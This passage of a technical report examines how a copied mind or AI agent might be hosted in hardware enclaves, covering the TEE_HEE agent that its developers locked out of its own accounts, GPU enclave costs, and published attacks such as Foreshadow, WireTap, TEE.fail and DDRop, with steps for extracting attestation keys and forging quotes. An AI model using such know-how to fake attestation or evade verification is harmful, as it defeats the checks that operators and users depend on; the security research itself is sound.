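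The TEE_HEE experiment, an AI agent with its own account on the social network X, shows what can happen when an important part stays outside the trusted execution environment. Members of the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain projects Teleport and Flashbots launched it on 29 October 2024. Nous Research explains that people held the passwords to earlier AI accounts, so followers could not tell whether a human had written or changed a post. The team wanted to prove that only the agent could use this account.

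The agent's program ran in a TDX enclave, in a virtual machine with no remote login. It opened a web browser and prompted the developers for the password to an email account. After checking that the account had no recovery options, it replaced the password with one it generated. It then changed the password on the X account, linked that account to the new mailbox, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It also generated a private key for an Ethereum wallet, which never left the enclave.

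Immediately after the password change, the program requested a quote with the account's name in the extra data field. Anyone who had read the public source code could conclude from this quote that the developers had locked themselves out. The agent then posted every 30 minutes. The program was set to reveal the credentials after seven days so that the developers could recover the account. They could also have switched off the machine at any time.

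TEE_HEE's enclave held the credentials, the agent's memory and the loop that decided when to act, but the language model ran elsewhere. To compose text, the program sent a query to OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to language models. Nous Research acknowledges that the team had to trust OpenRouter to run these queries faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could have substituted another model or typed the replies by hand without changing the attestation quote. The setup could therefore show that the developers had no access to the account, but not what was writing the posts.

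Even the part inside the enclave was hard to check. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, from the company whose software ran the virtual machine, explains that a runtime register recorded the hash of a configuration file naming the agent's program. The developers could not publish this file because it contained secret access keys, so they provided a cryptographic proof that it named the right program. Outsiders could download and inspect the operating system but could not yet rebuild it from source and be sure of getting identical bytes. Phala describes three registers as recording how the operating system started, but two of them contained only zeros, the value a register has before anything is recorded in it. Phala also wrote that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent, which is a stronger guarantee than chip makers give.

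Grigor and colleagues call the prototype limited in scope, though their framework also relies on outside model services to behave as described. The framework can use a notarised record of the encrypted connection to prove which answer a service sent, but not how the service produced it. A later agent project on the Flashbots forum, *TEE.CEO*, did run a model inside an enclave on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor. In the part of the system that handled private conversations, only the model was in an enclave.

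### How large the enclave has to be

Nobody knows how much computing a human mind needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a rough yardstick for one brain of 10¹⁶ operations per second, with a hundredfold spread, and 10¹⁵ bytes of memory. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) expects that a biologically detailed model would need an exascale computer (about 10¹⁸ operations per second) to run in real time. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) recalls once using 10²² to 10²⁵ "just to be on the safe side".

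Feng and colleagues give some idea of what current machines can do. Their simulation had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and ran on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. It needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. The neurons were very simple. The synapse strengths were drawn at random, so the simulation was not a copy of anybody's brain, and they never changed, so it could not learn.

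An enclave for such a mind would probably have to include graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in large neural networks. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works with TDX. The GPU starts in a protected state and signs its own attestation report, which the verifier checks along with the TDX quote. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the virtual machine only after this check. The verifier must also confirm that the report and the quote come from the same computer, because a host could present a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else.

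Several GPUs can share one enclave. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang tested a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, which the host can divide into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. The host's software sets up each group and decides how data travel between its members. A customer can check each GPU's report, but Yin and Wang found no way to attest this software or the routes it chose. The GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, which should limit what a dishonest host could learn by rerouting it.

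A human-sized mind would not fit in one of these servers. Each B300 GPU performed about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in their tests and had about 287 gigabytes of usable memory. Seven could supply 10¹⁶ operations per second, at least for the matrix multiplications that suit them best, but holding 10¹⁵ bytes would take about 3,500 GPUs, or some 440 servers. The original would have to check every server, and the host could corrupt the mind by breaking into just one. An artificial mind might be much smaller. Asad and Grunseid ran a language model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs in a single enclave.

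The protection also slows the work down, by amounts that vary widely. Asad and Grunseid measured the B200 figures below, and Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, measured the B300 figures.

| Work | GPU | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications | B300 | 0.2% |
| Running a language model, tuned software | B200 | about 1–3% |
| Running a language model, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
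| Running a language model, default settings | B300 | 13–27% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out, because every transfer has to pass through an encrypted channel. Yin and Wang measured a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds for each small transfer into the GPU. Standard software makes many such transfers and is designed to overlap them, which the channel does not allow. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, turning off one scheduling feature recovered 57% of the lost speed.

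The figure for training may be the best guide to a mind that keeps learning, since training also constantly changes the network's weights. A simulated brain could perform worse because it depends on huge numbers of small messages. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message was 357 bytes long and went to about 19,000 other processes. They bundled messages travelling the same way, which would probably also help inside an enclave. Between servers, Nvidia's confidential mode blocks the fastest route, in which a network card reads a GPU's memory directly, so the data have to pass through the main processors at both ends. Neither GPU study measured this, so their figures don't cover a mind spread over hundreds of servers.

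Running a copy more slowly does not damage it, and the copy would not notice if its simulated surroundings slowed down equally. The host would get less output, however, and Asad and Grunseid expect that most operators would give up confidentiality if protecting it halved their output. The original can withhold its key from any machine that has the protection switched off, but it then has to find a host who will accept the lost output or charge for it.

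## Who does the checking: the original, a proxy or the copy itself

So far in this report, the original has checked the quote. It could ask a proxy to do this instead, and the hosted copy may also want to check, since it has to live on the stranger's machine. The copy is closest to the hardware, but its evidence is much weaker than the original's.

### The original at home

The original sees the quote, its certificates and the copy's signed answer to a nonce, but does not see the machine itself. It has the advantage of deciding whether to trust the machine before handing anything over. Powell (2022) explains in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that attestation "delays and delegates" the decision whether to trust a virtual machine, leaving it to the virtual machine's owner.

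The original has to trust its own computer as well as the chip maker. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) counts the program that checks the quote as part of the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. An intruder on the original's computer could change the reference measurement or make the program accept every quote. The intruder could also copy the original, which presumably runs there unencrypted.

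### A third party acting for the original

The original may be paused or offline when the stranger's machine restarts and the loader needs the key K again, so a proxy could do the checking. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. Under the "passport" model, the host's machine sends its quote to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to anyone who trusts that verifier. Under the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the quote and forwards it to the verifier. Cloud companies already use signed results the first way. Microsoft's *What is guest attestation for confidential VMs?* describes a virtual machine that presents an attestation token to a service that manages secrets, then uses the secrets it receives to finish starting up.

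The proxy sees what the original would have seen but passes on only its verdict, so the original has to trust it to be honest, competent and secure against intruders. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party (here, the original) could first ask the verifier (the proxy) to attest its own software. The original would then have one quote to check instead of many, but that quote would depend on the same six premises.

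The proxy should also be independent of the host. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a Google service that customers can use to check quotes from Google's own machines, "if your trust model allows it". That may suit a customer who already trusts Google, but an original who used it would be relying on the host to vouch for itself.

A proxy that only gives verdicts does not need the decryption key K, but one that has to restart the copy while the original is away does, and it could then decrypt the mind on any computer. The original could instead split K between two friends. It gives one friend a random string K₁ and the other K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ gives 1 at each bit where the two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but the loader can combine them to recover it. Each friend checks the quote before sending their string. This protects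 the mind from one dishonest friend, though a forged quote would fool both.

People wanted to spread trust in this way long before current enclaves existed. In *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán (1998) asked how to protect a mobile agent, a program that moves between computers, from the computers that run it. They proposed tamper-proof hardware that would let several parties divide the problem of trust among themselves.

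### The copy asking about its own surroundings

The framework by Grigor and colleagues provides proofs for an outside verifier, but the agent might also want to know where it is running. It can ask its processor for a quote, but the processor may not be real. A host with a readable copy of the mind could run it in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, and choose every answer the emulator gives.

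In *Comments on "Private memory for KVM guests"* (2022), on the Linux news site LWN, a reader raises this problem for ordinary virtual machines, asking what prevents a host from running a guest entirely on a virtual processor. Another reader replies that the emulator lacks the chip maker's private key, so it cannot produce a quote that a remote machine would accept. The host could still fool the guest by patching the guest's own verification code, but the second reader says this doesn't matter, because the remote machine does the checking and sends the disk keys only afterwards. Intel's developer guide likewise assures the relying party that it is dealing with real hardware and not "some software emulation". The patching does matter to a copy that wants to check for itself where it is running, because the host could fool it in the same way.

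Suppose the copy brought the chip maker's root public key with it. It asks for a quote, and the emulator returns one signed with a key the host generated. The copy's software should reject this quote. But the host can write to all of the emulator's memory, so it can replace the root key with its own before the check, or change the result from "invalid" to "valid" afterwards.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2017) discusses people who want to check a public kiosk computer before using it. They cannot do the cryptography by hand, so they need a smart token, a small device they trust, to send the challenge and verify the reply. The copy has no equivalent, because every calculation it makes runs on the machine it is trying to check.

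Programs can run some useful tests on their surroundings. Roedel (2020) wrote one, *sev_verify_cbit.S*, for Linux on AMD chips, where a malicious hypervisor could misreport which setting marks memory as encrypted. Linux writes a random number to encrypted memory, switches to the new settings and reads the number back. If the number has changed, the machine halts. Roedel also added checks against a hypervisor that falsely reports that encryption is off, which would lead the virtual machine to write its data unencrypted. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a test in which two enclaves show that they are on the same machine by deriving the same key from its hardware.

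These tests can expose a host that lies to a program on a genuine processor, but an emulator can pass them all by returning the number that Linux wrote and giving both enclaves the same invented key. SGX enclaves cannot run the instruction that identifies the processor, so they have to ask the host, and Intel warns developers not to rely on the answer. When X99, a user of Intel's support forum, asked whether code could detect that it was inside an enclave, Intel offered no method and replied that enclave code is no different from ordinary code. Whether a mind could notice tampering by introspection is a separate question.

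### What the copy can infer from being awake

The copy has a better argument, which does not rely on anything the processor reports:

1. The original encrypted my state with K.
2. It released K only to a genuine enclave.
3. I am running.
4. So I am in a genuine enclave.

This argument has some merit. A host that has only the encrypted package cannot run the mind, so if the copy is awake, somebody must have had either K or a readable copy. The copy can be sure of line 3, but it cannot remember lines 1 and 2 because its memories of home stop just before the encryption. It remembers a plan to encrypt its state and check a quote, and has to assume that the original carried out the plan.

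Line 4 does not follow from lines 1 to 3. The argument also needs the premise that nobody has run the mind from a readable copy obtained some other way.

Suppose a thief copies the original's memory a minute before the original encrypts its state and releases K as planned. If the thief runs the stolen copy in an emulator, the copy remembers the plan and wrongly concludes that it is in an enclave. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano hopes to destroy any unprotected copies of himself after encrypting one. He also notes that his quantum scheme against copying would not stop an attacker who had an earlier copy, because the attacker could duplicate it and set up the scheme separately for each duplicate. In the running case, the original stays at home, so at least one unprotected copy always remains.

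If the host forged the loader's quote with a stolen attestation key, line 2 is false, and the original and the copy are both wrong about where the copy is.

A different problem arises if the enclave's memory leaks after launch. The original has checked a genuine quote, and the copy has woken in a genuine enclave and correctly concluded that it is there. An hour later, the host reads the enclave's memory and uses it to start a second copy in an emulator. The second copy remembers the whole hour, including any checks that succeeded, so it has the same evidence as the first and wrongly concludes that it is in the enclave.

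| What went wrong | Was the original right about the enclave at launch? | Which copies are wrong about where they are? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the mind before encryption | Yes | Those started from the stolen copy |
| The host has a stolen attestation key | No | The copy that K unlocked, and any made from it |
| The host read the enclave's memory later | Yes | Those started from the leaked memory |

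How worried the copy should be that it has been leaked depends partly on how it calculates the odds. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a leak, and a host with a leaked copy would start 1,000 of them. The copy could reason that it can only be a leaked copy if there was a leak, which puts the chance just below 1%. Or it could compare how many leaked and enclave copies it expects to exist with the same evidence it has. It would expect ten leaked copies for every one in an enclave, which puts its chance of being a leaked copy at about 91%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, but on the second, even a small risk of a leak can outweigh all the copy's other evidence.

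### A friend's signed statement

The copy could get help from a friend whose computer the host does not control. It would store the friend's public key before being sent to the host. Intel's guide similarly suggests building a known root certificate into an enclave so that the enclave can recognise the server that sends its secrets. *ReplicaTEE* (2018) also builds in a public key, which belongs to a proxy that checks enclaves for users who are not registered with Intel's attestation service.

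1. The friend sends a nonce. The copy's software draws a random number, R, and makes a new key pair. It requests a quote containing a hash of the nonce, R and the new public key.
2. The friend checks the quote, then signs a dated statement that names R and the public key.
3. The copy's software checks the friend's signature, and checks that R and the public key are its own.

The public key ties the connection to the software that the friend checked, as in the key-release exchange. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses the same method.

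The friend can tell the copy things it could not have known when it left, such as whether the original checked a quote before sending K, or whether the chip maker has since revoked a certificate. The friend's statement can also expose a thief who has a copy from before the encryption and runs it, unaltered, in an emulator. The thief has no genuine quote for the R and key pair that the stolen copy made, because a genuine enclave would make its own. The friend therefore refuses to sign and the copy hears nothing, but it would also hear nothing if the network failed.

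The host can do more if the enclave itself leaks. On a Fedora mailing list, one member described a similar attack, in which a host runs a genuine virtual machine beside an emulated one and passes the genuine signature across. Farnsworth (2022) replied that the guest can set up an encrypted connection that ends in memory the host cannot read, so the host can only cut it off. This answer fails if the memory leaks, because the connection's keys leak too.

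The host's easiest approach is to wait until the copy in the enclave has received the friend's statement, then start a second copy from that copy's memory. The second copy already has the statement, remembers R and holds the matching private key, so it finds nothing inconsistent.

If the second copy asks for a new statement, the host can relay one made for the first copy. The emulator supplies the second copy's random numbers, so a host who can still read the enclave's memory can wait for the first copy to draw a new R and give the second copy the same number. Software also makes key pairs from random numbers, so the host can make the two copies' key pairs match. The friend then checks the real enclave and signs one statement, which the host delivers to both copies.

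On AMD's chips, the host might not need to match anything. Powell explains that a virtual machine sends its requests for quotes through the hypervisor, encrypted with a key it has shared with the chip's firmware since launch. If that key leaked with the rest of the memory, the host could write a request containing the second copy's own R and public key. The hardware would sign a genuine quote, and the friend would have no reason to refuse.

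More simply, a host willing to alter the second copy's software can replace the friend's public key with its own and sign any statement it likes. Memorising the friend's key would not protect the copy, because the copy still needs software to check the signature, and the host can change that too.

The easier a valid attestation statement is to fake, the weaker it is as evidence that a copy is in an enclave. Suppose the copy starts with odds of ten to one that it is in an enclave. If a copy in an enclave would always receive a valid statement, and a copy in an emulator would seem to receive one only half the time, the statement raises the odds to twenty to one. If every host with a leaked copy can fake the statement, the odds stay at ten to one.

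## Stealing the key that signs the proof

Premise 2, that only genuine hardware can sign a quote, holds only while the attestation keys stay inside the hardware. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys, first with software alone and later with cheap equipment attached to the memory.

On an honest machine, the hardware computes the measurement in a quote, but nothing else ties that measurement to a real program. Someone who holds the attestation key can choose every value in the quote, including the measurement the verifier expects, an acceptable firmware version, a setting that shows debug mode is off, and the verifier's nonce. They can sign the quote on any computer, even one whose processor doesn't support enclaves. The verifier only compares values and tests a signature, so every check passes.

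A host could also forge the proof with a key stolen from someone else's machine. A verifier that accepts any genuine processor is therefore only as secure as the least protected one. If there were a million such processors, each with an independent one in a million chance of leaking its key, the chance that at least one key had leaked would be about 63%.

Early SGX made this problem worse by protecting its users' privacy. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody could link a quote to the machine that signed it, so one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of them. Intel's newer quotes identify the processor, but an original that has never dealt with this stranger does not know which processor to expect.

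### Keys taken by software

In speculative execution, a processor saves time by guessing the result of an unfinished check and carrying on, then discarding the work if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret byte with the value 83 and then fetched item 83 from a list of 256. A program that times the fetching of each item will find that item 83 arrives fastest, which reveals the secret.

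SGX defended against this by returning a dummy value to any program outside the enclave that tried to read enclave memory, even during speculative execution. Foreshadow got around this defence by first marking the memory as unavailable. Trying to read the memory then raised an error, but if the real data were in the cache closest to the processor core, the processor had already passed them to instructions that it later discarded.

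The attacker only had to run software on the same machine, and the basic attack did not need administrator rights. With those rights, the attacker could read an enclave's whole memory at any time, even if the enclave was not running and its code had no flaws. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) described another speculative-execution attack, which needed certain patterns in the enclave's code. Most of the standard software for building SGX enclaves contained those patterns. Both attacks extracted attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave.

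That enclave stored its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a second key that only the enclave could obtain from the processor. The Foreshadow researchers read this second key from the enclave's memory and used it to decrypt the attestation key. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019) reports that Intel's attestation service approved the researchers' counterfeit quotes. The code described in those quotes was running outside SGX, under the researchers' control.

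The researchers told Intel about the flaw in January 2018. The fix required changes to operating systems, hypervisors and the processors' microcode, which is low-level code that the chip maker can update after sale. Intel's investigation found related flaws that could expose the memory of ordinary virtual machines.

In 2020, SGAxe took keys from machines that already had patches for earlier attacks of this kind. It used CacheOut, a speculative execution flaw that researchers discovered after Intel had patched Spectre and Meltdown, according to the security site defuse.ca. The attack again ran as software on the victim's machine. The researchers recovered the storage keys of Intel's quoting enclave and used them to decrypt the attestation keys, according to The Hacker News (2020). They said they could then sign fake quotes, according to Windows Report's *Test attack exposes Intel SGX security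 vulnerabilities*. Intel released another microcode update. A verifier can require the latest update, but this only excludes flaws that Intel already knows about.

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that reads enclave data directly, without relying on speculation, timing or inference from a side channel. The flaw was in the part of the processor that handles interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and attend to something else. Software can read this part's settings as if they were ordinary memory. Some of the addresses had no defined contents, and reading them returned leftover data moving between two levels of cache, which could include decrypted enclave data. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues compare the flaw to a program that reads memory nobody has cleared.

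The researchers considered most systems safe because the attack needed administrator rights, but a stranger who hosts a mind has those rights. The stranger also runs the operating system, which can bring the contents of an enclave's memory pages into the cache by moving the pages in and out of protected memory, even while the enclave is idle.

In tests, Borrello and colleagues recovered a 128-bit encryption key in 1.35 seconds on average, with a 94% success rate. They also extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. They reported the flaw in December 2021, and Intel released microcode and software updates.

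The attack leaked about 335 bytes per second. At that rate, copying a mind of 10¹⁵ bytes would take about 95,000 years, even if the attack could reach every byte. A thief would therefore go after an attestation key, which is only a few dozen bytes long and lets the thief persuade the original to send the decryption key for the whole mind.

### WireTap

The next attacks read the key from the wires between the processor and its memory. They used an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only records the traffic, which an enclave machine encrypts.

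Lee, Jung and colleagues had already watched these wires in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, using the unencrypted memory addresses to work out which parts of its memory a program was using. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for an estimate that the equipment costs about $170,000. Some projects that relied on enclaves were reassured by such figures and argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

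The WireTap attack, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed on 30 September 2025, undermined that argument. It worked on SGX servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attacker needs physical access and an interposer made from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000.

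*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives more detail. Extracting a signing key took under 45 minutes, and Intel's standard verification software accepted the quotes the researchers forged with it. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that used SGX, including Secret Network, which keeps its users' data encrypted. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote and received the secret seed the network gives to trusted members. The researchers recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. Intel replied that its threat model does not cover physical attacks of this kind.

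### TEE.fail: from equal ciphertexts to a private key

Four weeks later, on 28 October 2025, an overlapping team disclosed TEE.fail, which did the same on DDR5 memory and so exposed TDX and AMD's newest processors to the attack. Intel lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, while WireTap had covered the third generation. The equipment again cost under $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could build it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

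The attack can work out a private key without breaking the encryption, because equal data at the same address give equal ciphertext, as described earlier.

Intel's provisioning key, the one that certifies attestation keys, signs with a common method called ECDSA. The signer has a permanent private key, d, and picks a new secret number, k, for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

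s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the signed message and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means both sides leave the same remainder when divided by n. Anyone with the message and its signature knows r, s and h, but cannot find d because k is also unknown. If k leaks, they can solve the equation for d.

In a toy example, let n = 23, h = 8, r = 4 and s = 18, and suppose an observer learns that k was 5. Then s × k = 18 × 5 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. So 8 + 4d must also leave 21, which means that 4d must leave 13. The only number below 23 that works is d = 9, which gives 4d = 36 = 23 + 13. Real signatures use far larger numbers, but an observer who knows all of k still needs only one signature, and a computer can solve the equation almost instantly.

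The observer gets k from how the program computes r. The program first fills a table with one value for every possible group of a few bits, then goes through k one group at a time and fetches the matching entry. With groups of four bits, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit k would take 64 lookups.

All these values are encrypted in memory, but the program fills the table in a known order, so the observer can record each ciphertext and the entry it belongs to. When the program later fetches an entry, the observer finds its ciphertext in this list and learns one group of bits of k. After the last fetch, the observer has all of k. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key this way from a single signing operation.

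Their interposer could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, but they also controlled the operating system, as any host does. This let them make the relevant data pass through that channel and follow the enclave's progress closely. The attack took about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer.

Programmers often protect cryptographic code by making it "constant-time", so that neither its running time nor the memory addresses it uses depend on the secret. This did not help against TEE.fail, which compares the encrypted values themselves. On an AMD machine, the researchers extracted a private signing key from the constant-time code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. They told The Hacker News that AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor was switched on.

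### What the forged quotes got past

Intel's verification software gives each machine a status. The best is "UpToDate", which means the machine has all the security updates Intel requires. TEE.fail took its key from a machine with this status and used it to forge a TDX quote with a measurement that did not correspond to any real program. The software accepted the quote as UpToDate.

A careful verifier would have rejected that quote because its measurement matched no reference value. But the nonsense measurement shows that whoever holds the key can sign any value, including the one the verifier expects.

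The researchers also got past the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which a large mind would probably need. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as if it came from their own. A verifier normally relies on the protected virtual machine to show that the graphics processor and the main processor belong together. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as calling such virtual machines the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system. Because the TDX quote was forged, there was no protected virtual machine, and the researchers controlled the software that was supposed to confirm the match. They could then run AI programs without protection while passing both checks.

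This demonstration used dstack, a software kit from Phala, which had described the TEE_HEE agent as safe even from physical tampering. Chuang and colleagues report that they could break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack. They also attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early, without anyone noticing.

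AMD's attestation key stays inside the co-processor, and TEE.fail did not extract it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to get the key on AMD's EPYC Milan servers using only software. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the co-processor decrypts its firmware to run their own code on it. They then used weak access controls on the chip's fuses to read the root secret from which the co-processor computes its signing keys.

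Stealing the root secret is worse than stealing one signing key, because the thief can also compute the new key that follows each firmware update. A verifier that requires the latest firmware would therefore still accept the thief's forged quotes.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on the day of its disclosure, and neither disputed that the attack works. Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

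For many customers this is a reasonable position. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. To attach an interposer there, someone would have to get the equipment inside, fit it to a live server and collect the results without anyone reporting it. An insider with 15 minutes alone might manage this, but a bank that rents servers from Google can accept that risk.

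Excluding physical attacks assumes that whoever has the machine will keep attackers away from it. In the running case, the stranger who has the machine is the person the original fears, and can take the machine apart at home, unobserved and without an accomplice. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that enclaves are meant to separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. If physical attacks are out of scope, that separation is incomplete, because the party that runs the chip must also provide its physical security. The original would have to rely on the stranger for that.

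Early SGX resisted this kind of attack because its ciphertexts changed, but Sakurai considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Experts demonstrated TEE.fail, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anybody has used it in a real attack. But a verifier can't detect a successful forgery, and a host who attacks their own machine has no reason to report it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The researchers suggest software changes that would hide repeated values, but these would probably be expensive. They would also have to cover Intel's own signing enclaves, since a thief who has the provisioning key does not need to attack the customer's program.

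A valid quote still has some value, because it excludes dishonest hosts who cannot forge one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 hosts would run the copy unprotected if they could get away with it. If only one of the 100 can afford the equipment to forge a quote and the other 99 give up, 901 hosts present valid quotes and 900 of them are honest, or 99.9%. If half of the 100 can forge quotes, the figure falls to 900 out of 950, or about 95%. Without quotes, it would be 90%. These host numbers are invented, but the fall in the equipment's price from $170,000 to under $1,000 moves the original towards the second case. How far depends on how many strangers have the skill and think a mind is worth the effort.

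### The original releases its key to a forger

Suppose the stranger has a stolen provisioning key. The original sends the encrypted copy and the loader as before, followed by the nonce N. The stranger saves the encrypted copy but never starts the loader. The stranger then generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop, hashes N together with the public key, and puts the hash in a forged quote next to M, the loader's expected measurement.

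The original makes every check it should, and they all pass. The signature is valid, and the certificates lead to Intel's real root because Intel certified the stolen key. The firmware version and settings are acceptable, the measurement equals M, and the hash matches the public key that came with the quote. So the original encrypts K, the key to the mind, with the stranger's public key and sends it.

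The stranger decrypts K and then the mind. The package also contains the secret signing key by which the original meant to recognise its copy, so the stranger can answer the second nonce correctly. Binding the public key to the quote stops the host from substituting its own key only if the host cannot forge the quote. No later message in the exchange can expose the fraud, because the stranger now holds every secret the real copy would have used to identify itself.

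Secret Network's test network made the same mistake when it accepted a forged WireTap quote and released its seed. Unlike the network, which could choose a new seed, the original cannot replace its mind. Intel has updated its revocation lists to counter fake quotes from a bot that the TEE.fail researchers set up, but revoking a stolen key does not recover anything a victim has already sent. The stranger still has a complete, readable mind and can edit it or run as many copies as their hardware allows.

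## Getting genuine hardware to vouch for the wrong program

A host may be able to make a genuine processor sign a false measurement without stealing an attestation key. Between 2024 and November 2026, researchers did this on both Intel and AMD servers by changing the measurement, which the hardware then signed correctly. These attacks broke premise 3, which says that genuine hardware signs only for what it loaded.

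### Where the measurement is kept

The hardware measures a program at launch but signs the quote only when someone requests it, so it has to store the measurement in between. AMD's co-processor computes the measurement once and writes it to the guest context page, a page of ordinary memory that also holds the virtual machine's security settings. To produce a quote, the co-processor reads the value back and signs it, so the quote shows what the page contained at signing.

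The co-processor encrypts this page with a key that it generates each time the server starts. But encryption does not prevent overwriting, and *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) points out that nothing checks the page for changes. Only the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory, stops the hypervisor from writing there. A host who gets around the table can start a harmless program, save its encrypted measurement, start a different program and paste the saved measurement into that program's page, all without decrypting anything.

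The ownership table is stored in ordinary memory. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, explain that it uses 16 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs a 16-gigabyte table, which is far too large to keep on the chip. AMD uses the table's own entries to protect it. Some of them cover the pages that hold the table and forbid the hypervisor to write to those pages.

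Intel's TDX module similarly keeps each virtual machine's measurement in a control structure in main memory, encrypted with that virtual machine's key.

In both designs, a quote's accuracy depends on records in memory modules that the host owns. The host can tamper with the modules or the wires leading to them. On AMD's chips, the host's software also configures part of the machine before the protections are in place, so the host can attack without opening the case.

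### Two addresses for one location

When a computer starts, each memory module reports its own size. BadRAM, an attack from 2024, made a module report more memory than it had.

Suppose a memory module has eight locations, numbered 0 to 7, but reports sixteen. The processor then also uses addresses 8 to 15. In binary, address 3 is 0011 and address 11 is 1011. The module ignores the leftmost digit, so both addresses lead to location 3. The ownership table may record that address 3 belongs to a protected virtual machine and address 11 to the host. When the host writes to address 11, as the table allows, it changes the data the virtual machine reads at address 3.

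BadRAM used such double addresses to bypass AMD's ownership table and forge attestation reports, as Schlüter and colleagues recount. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for double addresses when the machine starts.

Battering RAM, from 2025, creates the double address after that check has finished. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes an interposer for DDR4 memory that costs less than $50. It can ground two of the address wires, which makes the module read those two digits of the address as 0 whatever the processor sends. The attacker switches the interposer on only after the machine has started. This let the researchers read and write an SGX enclave's memory unencrypted, and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

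Battering RAM evades start-up checks because the fault it introduces begins only after start-up. But it does not work on the newer DDR5 memory, which sends addresses and commands in a different format. The original could therefore protect itself from this attack by refusing processors that use DDR4.

### Writes that never arrive

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, works on DDR5. It exploits the missing freshness in server memory encryption.

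A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds an error, it ignores the command and alerts the processor. The DDRop interposer introduces an error into a chosen write command and then blocks the alert. The module discards the write, but the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old contents stay in memory and still decrypt correctly.

The attacker turns a lost write into a forged quote on Intel TDX by exploiting page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical memory locations. Only the TDX module may edit these tables for protected virtual machines, because a host that could edit them could point one virtual machine at another's memory.

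1. The attacker starts a virtual machine of their own under TDX. They also prepare a page of memory so that its contents will decrypt to page-table entries of their choosing.
2. The TDX module takes this page to extend the virtual machine's page table, and writes empty entries over it. The interposer drops those writes, so the attacker's entries remain.
3. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any physical address, including the control structure that holds its own launch measurement. It overwrites that measurement with the measurement of a program that the verifier trusts.
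4. The virtual machine asks for an attestation report. The TDX module reads the false measurement and issues a valid report containing it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the step with the dropped page-table writes as fully deterministic, so the attacker doesn't depend on luck or timing. The control structure overwritten in step 3 is encrypted with the key of the virtual machine it describes, which here is the attacker's own, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to exactly what they intended.

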